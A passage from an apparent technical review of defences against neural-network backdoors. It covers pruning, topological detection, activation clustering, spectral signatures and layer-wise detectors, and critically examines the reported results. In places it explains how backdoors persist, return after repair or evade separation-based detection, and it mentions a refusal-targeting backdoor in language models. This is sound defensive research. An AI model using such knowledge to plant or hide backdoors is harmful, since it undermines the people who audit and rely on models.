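On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the seven attacks included one that creates a separate trigger for each image but omitted the second attack in the table. Both methods brought attack success to 1.6 per cent or less in six cases, with accuracy losses of up to 2.31 points. The exception was again the reflection attack, which fell from 80.61 per cent to 17.07 with the entropy measure and 23.79 with stored values. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their methods removed the backdoor totally on this dataset, which is too strong a claim for reflections. They suggested that reflections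 move the two peaks less far apart. (The two attack success rates for single-target BadNets, 0.86 and 1.60, are identical in the tables for both datasets, which may be a copying error.)

The comparison with stored values took 0.39 seconds on a ResNet18, and ten clean images were enough against BadNets, the blended pattern and poisoned images with correct labels. The comparison would not help if the attacker had altered the weights directly, without training on triggered images. Zheng and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests.

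### Telling backdoored models from clean ones

Pruning experiments usually start from a model already known to be backdoored. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disturbed units to test whether a model has a backdoor. They added increasing noise to all units' weights and biases, as Wu and Wang did, and checked how the model classified clean images. A backdoored model starts assigning images from every class to the target class at noise levels where a clean model still makes few errors. With noise added, a small fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for a clean network.

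Noise alone gave results that varied from one search to the next. BAN therefore adds a mask that divides the last hidden layer's outputs into a part that is enough for correct classification and a remainder. The disturbed network then classifies using only the remainder. BAN labels the model as backdoored if the errors concentrate in one class.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tested 20 clean and 100 backdoored models for each of three architectures. BAN flagged 290 of the 300 backdoored models and none of the 60 clean ones, nor any of 20 clean models trained on two larger datasets. With no false alarms in 80 clean models, the false-alarm rate for models like these is probably below 4 per cent. Because they include so many clean models, these results are much better evidence than NIST's utilization experiments that backdoored models differ measurably from clean ones. They do not show that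 the backdoor sits in a few units, because the noise disturbs all units at once.

Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), at NIST, tried a simpler approach in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*. They made up to 15 pruned copies of each model, removing a different group of convolutional filters from every layer for each copy. They usually ranked the filters by the total size of their weights. They then measured each copy's accuracy on a few clean images and fitted a linear formula that predicts from these accuracies whether the model is backdoored. The formula was right for 69.73 per cent of 1,000 models from the first round of the TrojAI challenge and 82.41 per cent of 1,104 models from the second. Half the models in each round were clean, so guessing would be right for about 50 per cent.

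The higher figure, from the second round, is weaker evidence than the first-round figure. The second round had 22 architectures, with about 50 models each, and Bajcsy and Majurski fitted a separate formula for each architecture, nearly always using 15 accuracies and a constant. They describe no separate set of test models. If they scored each formula on the models they had fitted it to, a formula with 16 adjustable numbers would classify about 75 per cent of 50 models correctly even if the labels were random. They also chose the best of up to 20 pruning settings for each architecture, which would raise the score further. The first round had over 300 models per architecture on average, and the same calculation gives about 59 per cent, so a score near 70 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

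### How few units are enough

The successful pruning experiments set an upper limit on how many units a defender has to remove. Wu and Wang removed 233 of the 4,810 units in their ResNet18, or 4.8 per cent. In a small network trained on MNIST, removing two units from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43 per cent and left accuracy at 99.04 per cent. Removing 150 units from the fully connected layer worked less well, leaving attack success at 4.42 per cent and accuracy at 92.48 per cent.

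Zheng and colleagues did not need to remove many units either. Their thresholds were three standard deviations below the average on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny ImageNet. In any set of numbers, at most 10 per cent can lie three or more standard deviations below the average, and at most 5.9 per cent can lie four or more below it, so the method could prune no more than those shares of each layer. This was enough for most attacks, but the limit means the method would fail if a backdoor were spread evenly over half a layer.

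Pruning can also lower attack success by damaging the network in general, so a pruning result is informative about the backdoor only if accuracy is preserved. When Wu and Wang repeated their procedure without the disturbance, attack success still became low once they had pruned more than 5 per cent of the units, but accuracy also dropped sharply.

The results also depend on details of the attack and the defence. Three groups applied adversarial neuron pruning to a blended trigger in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. After pruning, the attack succeeded 0.46 per cent of the time for Wu and Wang, 5.03 per cent for Zheng and colleagues, and 97.24 per cent for Xu and colleagues, who used the method's default settings. One successful removal is weak evidence of how a similar backdoor is arranged in another network.

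Recent work has not settled how well defenders can find the units that respond to a trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses as its reference measure how much a unit's activation changes when the trigger appears. Calculating this change requires knowing the trigger. According to the paper's review of earlier methods, even the newer ones that use only clean data have limited success in identifying the units with large changes.

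### Backdoor units that also serve a clean class

If pruning a unit disables a backdoor, the backdoor depended on that unit in that model, at least in combination with the others removed. The unit may also have had other functions. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, looked for these by measuring accuracy on each class before and after repair. They applied six repair methods to BadNets, warping and image-dependent backdoors, and kept the most accurate repaired version whose attack success was at most 10 per cent.

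On CIFAR-100, adversarial neuron pruning reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate to 5.73 per cent, and overall accuracy fell by only 1.91 points. But accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points, compared with 24.33 points for the next-worst class. On CIFAR-10, the target class lost 15.53 points and no other class lost more than 2.03. The target class had the largest drop in all three repetitions on both datasets. The attacker chose this class in advance, so the result does not come from searching 100 classes for the largest drop.

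The obvious explanation is that the backdoor and the target class share units, as in the bottom row of the invented example. The selection rule could also contribute. Adversarial neuron pruning may remove a unit that detects the target class in clean images, whether or not the trigger uses it, because turning that unit up can push other images towards the target class.

Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from the same CIFAR-100 model but lowered accuracy on the target class by only 3.33 points. Either it removed different units, or its retraining taught the remaining ones to recognize the class again. Adversarial neuron pruning did not lower target-class accuracy at all on German traffic signs, and in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was never the one that lost the most accuracy. Therefore, only some backdoored models use the same units to respond to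 the trigger and to recognize the target class.

Sharing also seems likely in attacks that leave every label correct. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that pruning quiet units failed against such an attack in spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, and attributes this to the trigger using neurons that also do normal work. The defence in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) looks for components that matter to both the clean task and the backdoor. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which studied language models, pruning attention heads or whole layers weakened a backdoor against refusals faster than it weakened general ability, but a backdoor affecting sentiment was at least as widely distributed as general ability.

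### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate after repair may not last. Song and colleagues cite experiments by Min and colleagues in which backdoors quickly returned to models that had scored well after purification. They also cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which suppressed backdoors stayed dormant until an attacker reactivated them. Both sets of experiments concern repair in general, including retraining as well as pruning, so they do not establish how often backdoors return after pruning.

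Pruning permanently removes a unit's contribution, but the trigger may still affect other units that are too weak to change the label on their own. Further training could strengthen them. A direct test would be to retrain a pruned model and a clean model on the same few triggered images. If the pruned model learned the backdoor sooner than the clean model, some of the link between trigger and label must have survived in the units the defender kept.

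## Units that fire together across distant layers

Most of the pruning methods described so far score each unit separately. Another approach is to record which units vary together. If a backdoor makes the label depend on a trigger, some units near the output should rise and fall with the units near the input that detect it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for such links in several hundred clean and backdoored models. (They are a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who pruned units by their pre-activations.)

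### From activations to distances

The method starts from a co-activation graph. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) defines this as a network in which each node is a unit and the weight of each link is the correlation between two units' activations over a set of inputs. To build one, Zheng and colleagues run a set of images through a model, record every sampled unit's activation for each image, and correlate all pairs of units, including units in different layers with no direct connection. They then turn each correlation ρ into a distance:

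distance = 1 − ρ

Units that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, and uncorrelated units are at distance 1. Units that move in opposite directions are more than 1 apart, even if one unit's output perfectly predicts the other's.

In timing tests, Zheng and colleagues used 1,496 units per model, which makes 1,118,260 pairs. To summarize the distances between so many pairs, they used persistent homology, a method that tracks which groups and loops form as the maximum distance for counting two units as close increases.

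### Groups and loops among four units

In an example with four units, A to D, arranged in a ring, the correlations between neighbours are 0.7 (A and B), 0.6 (B and C), 0.5 (C and D) and 0.4 (D and A). The correlations across the ring are 0.2 (A and C) and 0.1 (B and D). We raise a threshold from zero and link two units as soon as it reaches the distance between them.

| Threshold | New link | Groups | Open loops |
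|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | A–B | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | B–C | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C–D | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | D–A | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | A–C | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | B–D | 1 | 0 |

Each unit starts as its own group, and a group "dies" when it merges with another. The three deaths occur at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the average death time is 0.4. The loop is "born" at 0.6, when the link between D and A closes the ring. At 0.8, the link between A and C divides the ring into two triangles. The method fills in any triangle of three linked units, so the loop dies. Its persistence, or lifespan, is 0.2.

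A loop lasts only if units on opposite sides of it are much less correlated than neighbouring ones. If a backdoor made many units respond to the trigger in the same way, they would merge early and lower the average death time, but they wouldn't form a lasting loop.

Zheng and colleagues constructed an example to show that a backdoor can create a lasting loop. The clean data are two clusters of points, one on the left and one on the right. The trigger moves a point upwards and reverses its label. A clean network only has to tell left from right, while a backdoored one must also tell up from down and combine the two, as in an exclusive or. The researchers chose the weights of two such networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of four units. With Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, the backdoored network has a loop that lasts from 0.42 to 1.33, and the clean network has none. A clean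 network could have the same loop if its ordinary task were an exclusive or, so a lasting loop does not by itself prove that a network has a backdoor.

### Clean and backdoored models on the same images

For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 models on MNIST. The trigger was a small mark, shaped like a reversed Greek lambda, in a random corner of the image. It caused the backdoored models to classify images from one source class as one target class. They gave all 140 models a mixture of clean and triggered images.

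Unlike NIST's experiment with the Kelvin filter, this comparison includes clean models shown triggered images, so the trigger's pixels alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups. The 70 models in each group are enough to show how much ordinary models vary.

In the backdoored models, groups of units merged at smaller distances on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. The researchers suggest that learning the trigger uses extra capacity, so more units are active and more of them become correlated.

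Although the averages differ significantly, not every backdoored model stands out. In the slides *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, 2021), one of the researchers describes the backdoored models' maximum persistence as having two peaks, with highly persistent loops in only some models.

Zheng and colleagues also proved that, with enough independent images, the measured births and deaths are close to those that unlimited images would give. The number of images must be at least

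16R⁶ (ln N + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

where N is the number of models, m the number of units in the largest, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. If the correlation uses products of activations, R is an upper limit on the size of those products and r a lower limit on each unit's mean squared activation. In the most favourable case, where R and r are both 1, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 36,000 images for 140 models of 1,496 units. The theorem covers errors from using too few images, but not whether a backdoor caused the difference between two models.

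### Links between shallow and deep layers

In the backdoored models, the most persistent loop often contained a link between a unit in a shallow layer, close to the input, and one in a deep layer. Zheng and colleagues rarely saw such links in clean models. They called them short-cuts and compared them to a reflex arc, the nerve path behind an automatic movement. A trigger is usually a small, local pattern that shallow units can detect, and a backdoored model's final label depends heavily on whether the trigger is present.

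To test this, they measured a link's length as the difference between its two units' layer numbers. A link from layer 3 to layer 15 has a length of 12, and a link within one layer has a length of 0. The test used only triggered images.

They first averaged the lengths of links that merge two groups, using the 1,000 with the highest death times in each model. The average was higher in backdoored models (p ≤ 0.001). They then averaged the lengths of the longest links in each of the 500 most persistent loops. This average was also higher in backdoored models, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.017).

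With 70 models per group, a p-value of 0.017 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the averages were normally distributed, a randomly chosen backdoored model would have longer links than a randomly chosen clean one only about 61 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues found clearly long short-cuts in about 10 of the 70 backdoored models but did not explain how those models differ from the rest.

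The loop measurement also depends on which ring of links the software selects. Several rings can surround the same gap, and Zheng and colleagues used a method chosen for its speed to extract one of them. A different ring could have a different longest link.

### Detection without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not repeat any of these measurements. Zheng and colleagues therefore took a few clean images and made many copies of each, setting one randomly chosen pixel in each copy to a random value. They also describe changing small patches. When they calculated the correlations from these copies, the 70 clean and 70 backdoored models still differed significantly in average death time and maximum persistence. They did not report short-cut lengths for these images, so the detector they built next may rely on a difference other than short-cut length.

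The detector is a small neural network that takes 12 topological features of a model, including the two above, and predicts whether the model is backdoored. The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the models in a collection, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times. Each cell below gives the average accuracy in per cent, then the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 and an AUC of about 0.5.

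| Models | Number | Topological features | Simple correlation features | Best of three other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 140 | 85 / 0.89 | 59 / 0.62 | 58 / 0.54 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 120 | 87 / 0.97 | 56 / 0.55 | 71 / 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 120 | 93 / 0.97 | 72 / 0.81 | 64 / 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 120 | 84 / 0.93 | 58 / 0.66 | 59 / 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, correctly labelled poison | 111 | 100 / 1.00 | 96 / 1.00 | 78 / 0.81 |

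(The architecture in the last row is ResNet32 according to the text of the paper and ResNet18 according to its table.)

The topological features did best in every row, but each test set had only 22 to 28 models, so one model changes accuracy by about four points. Accuracy was lower on traffic-sign models from the TrojAI challenge, at 77 per cent for ResNets and 62 per cent for DenseNets.

The three other detectors were Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that changes a model's labels; universal litmus patterns, which are test images optimized to reveal backdoors; and DFTND, which compares a model's last hidden layer on clean and adversarial images. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is somewhat uneven. That method assumes a trigger that works on every class, while the backdoors in the first four rows affect only one class. It also works without the labelled collection of models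 that the topological detector needs.

The simple correlation features were the five largest singular values of the correlation matrix and its overall size after each of three cut-offs, eight numbers in all. The topological features did better, but they come from the same matrix, so the result shows only that they summarize it better than these eight numbers do. It does not establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the short-cuts cannot be seen by inspecting the matrix directly. For correctly labelled poison, the eight numbers did almost as well as the topological features.

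### Comparing models without matching their units

Reordering a model's units reorders the rows and columns of its correlation matrix but doesn't change the distance between any two units. The groups and loops therefore form at the same thresholds, and researchers can compare separately trained models without matching their units. Multiplying a unit's outputs by a positive constant doesn't change the distances either.

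Redundant units lower the average death time. If each of the four units in the example had an exact copy, four more merges would occur at distance 0, and the average would fall from 0.4 to 0.17. The loop's persistence would stay the same. Average death times are therefore best compared between models of the same architecture, with units sampled in the same way.

The summary also leaves out what the units encode. Two units that both respond to cats can be as close as two that both respond to dogs, so neither the death times nor the persistence of loops can identify the source or target class. Researchers can look up the units in a loop and test what they respond to, but they have to do this separately for each model.

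Building a separate graph for each class would keep more of this information. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) selects the most active units in a layer for each class and, for each pair of these units, counts the images of that class on which both exceed their average activation. It then sums the counts across classes. Skipping the sum would leave one graph per class, but each graph would still cover only one layer, so it could not show links between distant layers.

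### Correlation and causal paths

A shallow and a deep unit can be strongly correlated without the first affecting the second, because the trigger could affect both by different routes. Suppose two units vary independently on clean images, each with a variance of 1, and the trigger adds 3 to both outputs. If a fifth of the images have the trigger, the units' covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44 and each unit's variance is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44. Their correlation is 1.44 / 2.44 ≈ 0.59, even if silencing the shallow unit would leave the deep one unchanged.

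Using only triggered images, as in the test of link lengths, would remove this effect if the correlations were Pearson's, because the trigger would add the same amount every time, though its position would still vary. But Zheng and colleagues mention Pearson's correlation only as an example, and their timing results suggest that they used something else. In four of the 20 models listed, every pair of units was linked by a distance of 1.0001, so practically no pair had a negative correlation. With over a million pairs, that would be extraordinary for Pearson's correlation but normal for a version that does not subtract each unit's mean, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

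Under that version, the trigger can bring units closer even when every image contains it. If the two independent units average 2 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, their correlation rises from 4/5 = 0.80 to 25/26 = 0.96.

Silencing the shallow unit on triggered images would directly test whether the link is part of a causal path. It probably is if the deep unit's response and the attack success rate both fall, and if silencing equally active units in the same shallow layer has less effect. Zheng and colleagues did not report such a test.

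Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, did intervene, but on a different kind of shortcut. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions and add it to their output. The researchers multiplied the skipped signal by a factor γ:

block output = f(input) + γ × input

where f stands for the convolutions. Lowering γ in certain blocks of a backdoored ResNet18 reduced attack success faster than accuracy. In a model trained on German traffic signs with a BadNets backdoor, removing the skip connection from the most sensitive part of the network cut attack success from 95.38 to 0.65 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 98.25 to 97.61. The backdoor in that model therefore depended on the connection.

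On CIFAR-10, the same step reduced attack success to 0 for all four attacks tested, but accuracy fell to between 12.78 and 21.57 per cent, so general damage to the network may have removed the backdoor. Yang and colleagues also found that weakening the skip connections during training had almost no effect on attack success, and noted that attackers can backdoor networks that have no skip connections. A skip connection can therefore carry a backdoor in one trained model even though backdoors in general don't require one. These experiments do not test whether the correlated units that Zheng's group found lie on the same route.

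Other research suggests that the trigger does not take over the whole network early on. *TED++* (2025), which follows individual images through the layers, describes triggered images as starting close to benign classes and shifting towards the target class only in deeper layers. Short-cuts could still exist if a few shallow units detected the trigger while most others continued to represent the original object.

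### Similar differences without a backdoor

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, applied the same method to other cases where a network learns an unintended rule, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. They trained 70 ResNet18 models on each of six "unlearnable" versions of CIFAR-10, whose images have faint changes that prevent a network from learning useful patterns. In all six groups, the average persistence of loops differed significantly from that of 70 clean models. They also report differences between biased and fairer models trained on photographs of faces.

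Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that learned shortcuts in general leave a trace in how units vary together, and they hope that one method can detect many kinds of shortcut. This generality is a drawback for someone looking only for backdoors, because a detector trained only on backdoored models and ordinary clean ones might flag a model that nobody had tampered with but that had learned to use grass as a shortcut.

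## Clean and triggered images inside the target class

A backdoor puts two kinds of image under one label, such as real speed limit signs and stop signs with a sticker. The network uses different evidence for each kind, so their hidden-layer activations may differ. The target class would then contain two groups of images where other classes have one, much as a single backdoor unit can have two peaks in its pre-activations. Researchers can look for these groups within a single model.

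### Clustering the images of each label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a network on the untrusted data, ran every training image through it and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, they reduced each image's activations to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent weighted sums of the units. They then divided the label's images into two clusters with k-means. K-means assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

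Activation clustering needs the labelled training set, including any poisoned images, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it. It does not need any images known to be clean.

The method distinguished poisoned from clean images with 99.97 per cent accuracy on MNIST data that was 10 per cent poisoned, with each triggered digit labelled as the next digit up. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.61 per cent, so the separation comes mainly from the network's processing. On traffic signs, with stop signs labelled as speed limits, accuracy was 100 per cent.

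K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One is to compare the clusters' sizes, since poison usually makes up a small share of a class. Another is the silhouette score, which is higher when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The third is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed images. If the cluster is poisoned, the number of images the network assigns to their labeled class, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class, should be low.

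| Class | Cluster sizes | Silhouette score | Ratio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2, poisoned | 15% / 85% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Warning signs, poisoned | 29% / 71% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Digit 4, clean | 30% / 70% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Digits 7 to 9 merged, clean | 30% / 70% | 0.11 | 23.74 |

The poisoned warning signs and the clean fours have almost the same cluster sizes and the same silhouette score, and only retraining distinguishes them. Across the nine image classes and one film-review class tested, the ratio was at most 0.13 with poison and at least 3.54 without it.

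### The direction that separates two groups

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction in a layer's activations instead of dividing the images into clusters. For each label, they subtract the average activations from those of every image and find v, the direction of length 1 along which the images vary most. Each image then gets the score

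score = ((r − m) · v)²

where r is the list of the image's activations and m is the average for the label. They remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network from scratch.

An invented class and a layer with two units show how this works. Clean images average 7 on the first unit and 4 on the second, and triggered images average 4 and 8. Within each group, the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. If a tenth of the images are triggered, the average for the whole class is (6.7, 4.4). The two group centres are 5 apart, along the direction (−0.6, 0.8), and

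variance along (−0.6, 0.8) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 3.25

The variance at right angles to this direction is only 1, so v is (−0.6, 0.8). Along v, the centre of the clean group is at −0.5 and scores 0.25, while the centre of the triggered group is at 4.5 and scores 20.25.

This method also needs the labelled training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. It removes one and a half times that limit from every class, so it discards clean images even when no images are poisoned.

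Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups reliably if

(distance between centres)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With σ = 1, the distance must be at least 7.7 for a poisoned share of 10 per cent and 24.5 for 1 per cent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The invented groups are only 5 apart and still hardly overlap.

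In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the target class contained 5,000 clean images and 250 or 500 triggered images from another class. The trigger was a coloured pixel, an X or an L. In one case, adding triggered car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

For most triggers, the method removed all or nearly all the poisoned images. It did worst when the backdoor was weak. In one model with an attack success rate of 74.2 per cent, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. Retraining still reduced the attack success rate to 2 per cent. Tran and colleagues found that a clean network assigned 1.2 per cent of triggered images to the target class, close to the retrained model's rate, so little of the backdoor was left.

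### Clean classes with two groups

A clean class can also have two groups, such as red and blue signs under one label. Suppose half the clean images in the invented class show red signs and half show blue ones, with centres 4 apart at right angles to the trigger direction. The triggered images lie midway between them in colour. The variance along the colour direction is then

1 + 0.9 × 2² = 4.6

This is more than the 3.25 along the trigger direction, so v now separates red from blue. The triggered images get low scores, and the method removes clean signs instead. With these numbers, k-means would also divide the class by colour.

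Both research groups tested this possibility by merging classes. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Activation clustering still identified the poison with 99.9 per cent accuracy. It was also fully accurate on a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to road dips. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets, and their method removed every poisoned car image.

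Chen and colleagues suggest that a network does not have to separate sevens from eights if both have the same label, but does have to separate fours from sevens, so the poisoned fours remain close to ordinary fours. Their plots of the activations support this explanation. But merging a few digits does not test the case where a network needs a distinction within one class to recognize another. For example, if sign colour matters for other labels, the late layers may keep red and blue signs apart even where they share a label.

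Later results show that finding two groups is weak evidence of poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to networks that nobody had attacked, using triggers found after training. Silhouette scores for clean images alone overlapped with those for mixtures of clean and triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

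### Correct labels and subtle triggers

In attacks that leave every label correct, clean and poisoned images have more in common because they differ only in the trigger and any added distortion. This also makes the retraining test less reliable, because a new network trained without the poisoned speed limit signs would probably still correctly label them "speed limit". The poisoned signs would then look legitimate even if the clustering had isolated them perfectly.

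*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that, for most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in an attack that left the labels correct. According to the 2021 survey by Guo and colleagues, subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave clean and triggered images poorly separated. Tran and colleagues had more success with such small triggers, so the outcome may depend on the network, the layer or the strength of the backdoor. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that many published attacks produce separate groups, but presents attacks designed to avoid this separation.

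### Where the gap peaks

The layer that researchers examine can determine whether they see two groups at all. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared clean and triggered images throughout the network. (A shorter version, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2024.)

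At each layer, they averaged the activations of some clean target-class images to get a centre c. For any other image with activations a, they calculated

cosine similarity = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The cosine similarity of a and c is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. In the invented example, before the colours were added, the centre of the triggered group has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the clean centre.

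In the second half of the network, clean images approach the centre of their class first. Triggered images stay farther away for a few more layers, then move towards it as the trigger takes effect, so the gap is usually widest shortly before the output. Jebreel and colleagues can estimate this layer without triggered images by finding where the similarity of clean images rises most. The gap is usually widest at that layer or one of the two before it.

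To detect triggered images, the method adds up the similarities in these three layers. It flags an image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the assigned class. This requires the model and a few clean images per class but not the training set, so a user can check images as they arrive.

The best layer for detecting triggered images varied with the attack. The table shows the percentage detected from individual layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, for two kinds of trigger.

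| Layer | Geometric warp | Trigger that varies by image |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 78.65 |
| 7 | 68.82 | 88.81 |
| 8 | 98.08 | 99.65 |
| 9 | 59.82 | 99.10 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Three chosen layers | 91.04 | 99.12 |

Layer 10 apparently computes the class scores, so clean and triggered images must both score highest for the same class there. Detection usually uses layer 9, the layer just before it, but this misses about 40 per cent of the warped images.

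The architecture and dataset may matter too. With a BadNets trigger, clean and triggered images were almost indistinguishable at the end of the convolutional layers in MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on German traffic signs. Activation clustering detected 0.3 per cent of the triggered images when it used the usual layer and 96.32 per cent when it used the layers that Jebreel and colleagues selected. The warp attack on this network was an exception to their rule, because the gap was widest outside the three layers. Both networks are convolutional, so the pattern may not hold for vision transformers.

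Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector found 98.09 per cent of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.34 per cent of clean ones. On traffic signs, it found nearly all triggered images but flagged 5.92 per cent of clean ones. If one sign in a thousand carried a trigger, the detector would raise about 59 false alarms for each real detection.

One of the six attacks used correctly labelled poison, and the detector found every triggered image from it on both datasets. This is consistent with the weaker results for training data, because when the attacker uses the finished model, the trigger appears on images from other classes, which still resemble their own class in the middle layers. The gap therefore partly reflects what the image shows, not only the trigger, and an ordinary stop sign that the network mistakes for a speed limit sign might also be far from the centre.

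Jebreel and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to bring triggered images closer to the target class's centre. They weighted this aim by β in the training loss and the original loss by 1 − β. At β = 0.9, the detector still found 94.2 per cent of triggered images, and the model's accuracy was 90.33 per cent. At 0.91, detection fell to 24.2 per cent, but accuracy also fell to 79.97 per cent, which would make a user suspicious. The attacker must control training for this attack, not just add images.

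### Testing what a cluster does

Guo, Tondi and Barni, who also wrote the 2021 survey, later tried to solve the problem of clean classes with several groups. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) found that clean classes do split into several clusters. Its method, CCA-UD, therefore tests whether the features that distinguish a cluster can change the label of other images.

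The method first reduces each image's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then applies DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense region as a cluster and so doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. For each cluster, it returns to the full activations and calculates

difference = average of the cluster − average of clean images of that class

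The method adds this difference to the activations of clean images from all other classes, sets negative values to zero and runs the rest of the network. If most of these images now receive the label under inspection, the method counts the cluster as poisoned. Adding a trigger's features should make the network assign arbitrary signs to that class, but adding the difference for a cluster of blue signs, roughly "more blue, less red", should not.

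CCA-UD needs the training set, the model and a small clean sample of every class. Guo and colleagues tested it at many poisoning rates, which they define as the poisoned share of the target class. The table shows results on MNIST with a 3 × 3 pixel patch and false labels. The AUC measures how well each method ranks poisoned images above clean ones.

| Poisoned share | AUC, activation clustering | AUC, CCA-UD | Poison found by CCA-UD |
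|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 | 90.8% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 55% | 0.001 | 1.000 | 100% |

Activation clustering works poorly when few images in the target class are poisoned, because k-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly. When most are poisoned, it labels the clean images as poisoned and the poisoned images as clean, because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

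When the poisoned images kept their correct labels, CCA-UD found at least 95 per cent of them at every poisoning rate tested. But these attacks succeeded for only three to five of the ten target classes, so the averages come from few models. In Guo and colleagues' table, CCA-UD's average AUC with correct labels is 0.981, slightly below 0.984 for SCAn and 0.990 for Beatrix, although they say that CCA-UD did best in all three MNIST settings.

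The detection threshold flags about 5 per cent of clean images by design, even when the dataset contains no poison. A few flagged images are therefore not evidence of an attack.

Guo and colleagues also report that after UMAP, clean and poisoned images are well separated in every layer, so the choice of layer hardly matters. This need not conflict with the results of Jebreel and colleagues, who measured only how similar each image's activations were to one centre in each layer. Two groups can be equally similar to that centre and still lie in different places, and UMAP would show the separation because it maps which images are neighbours.

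### Information about images and predictions

The methods so far examine a trained network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, followed the two groups during training. The information bottleneck is the idea that a good hidden layer keeps what is useful for predicting the label and discards other details of the image. Liu and colleagues estimated two quantities for the last hidden layer T:

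I(X; T), the information that the layer keeps about the image X

I(T; Y′), the information that it carries about the model's own predicted probabilities Y′

They made separate estimates for each class and, within the target class, separate estimates for clean and triggered images. The true label would be useless here because it is the same for every image in a class, so its mutual information with the layer is zero.

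I(X; T) has the same problem as counting activation patterns in a wide layer. An ordinary network gives every image a slightly different output, so I(X; T) depends only on the number of images. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations during both training and measurement. Images whose activations differ by less than the noise become hard to tell apart, so I(X; T) roughly measures how many groups of images the layer still distinguishes.

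In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent poison, the results depended on the attack:

- **BadNets patch:** Triggered images quickly formed their own cluster, which later divided into smaller ones. They kept more information about the image than clean images did, and about as much about the prediction.
- **Blended pattern:** Triggered images formed a small, compact cluster, and I(X; T) fell almost to zero.
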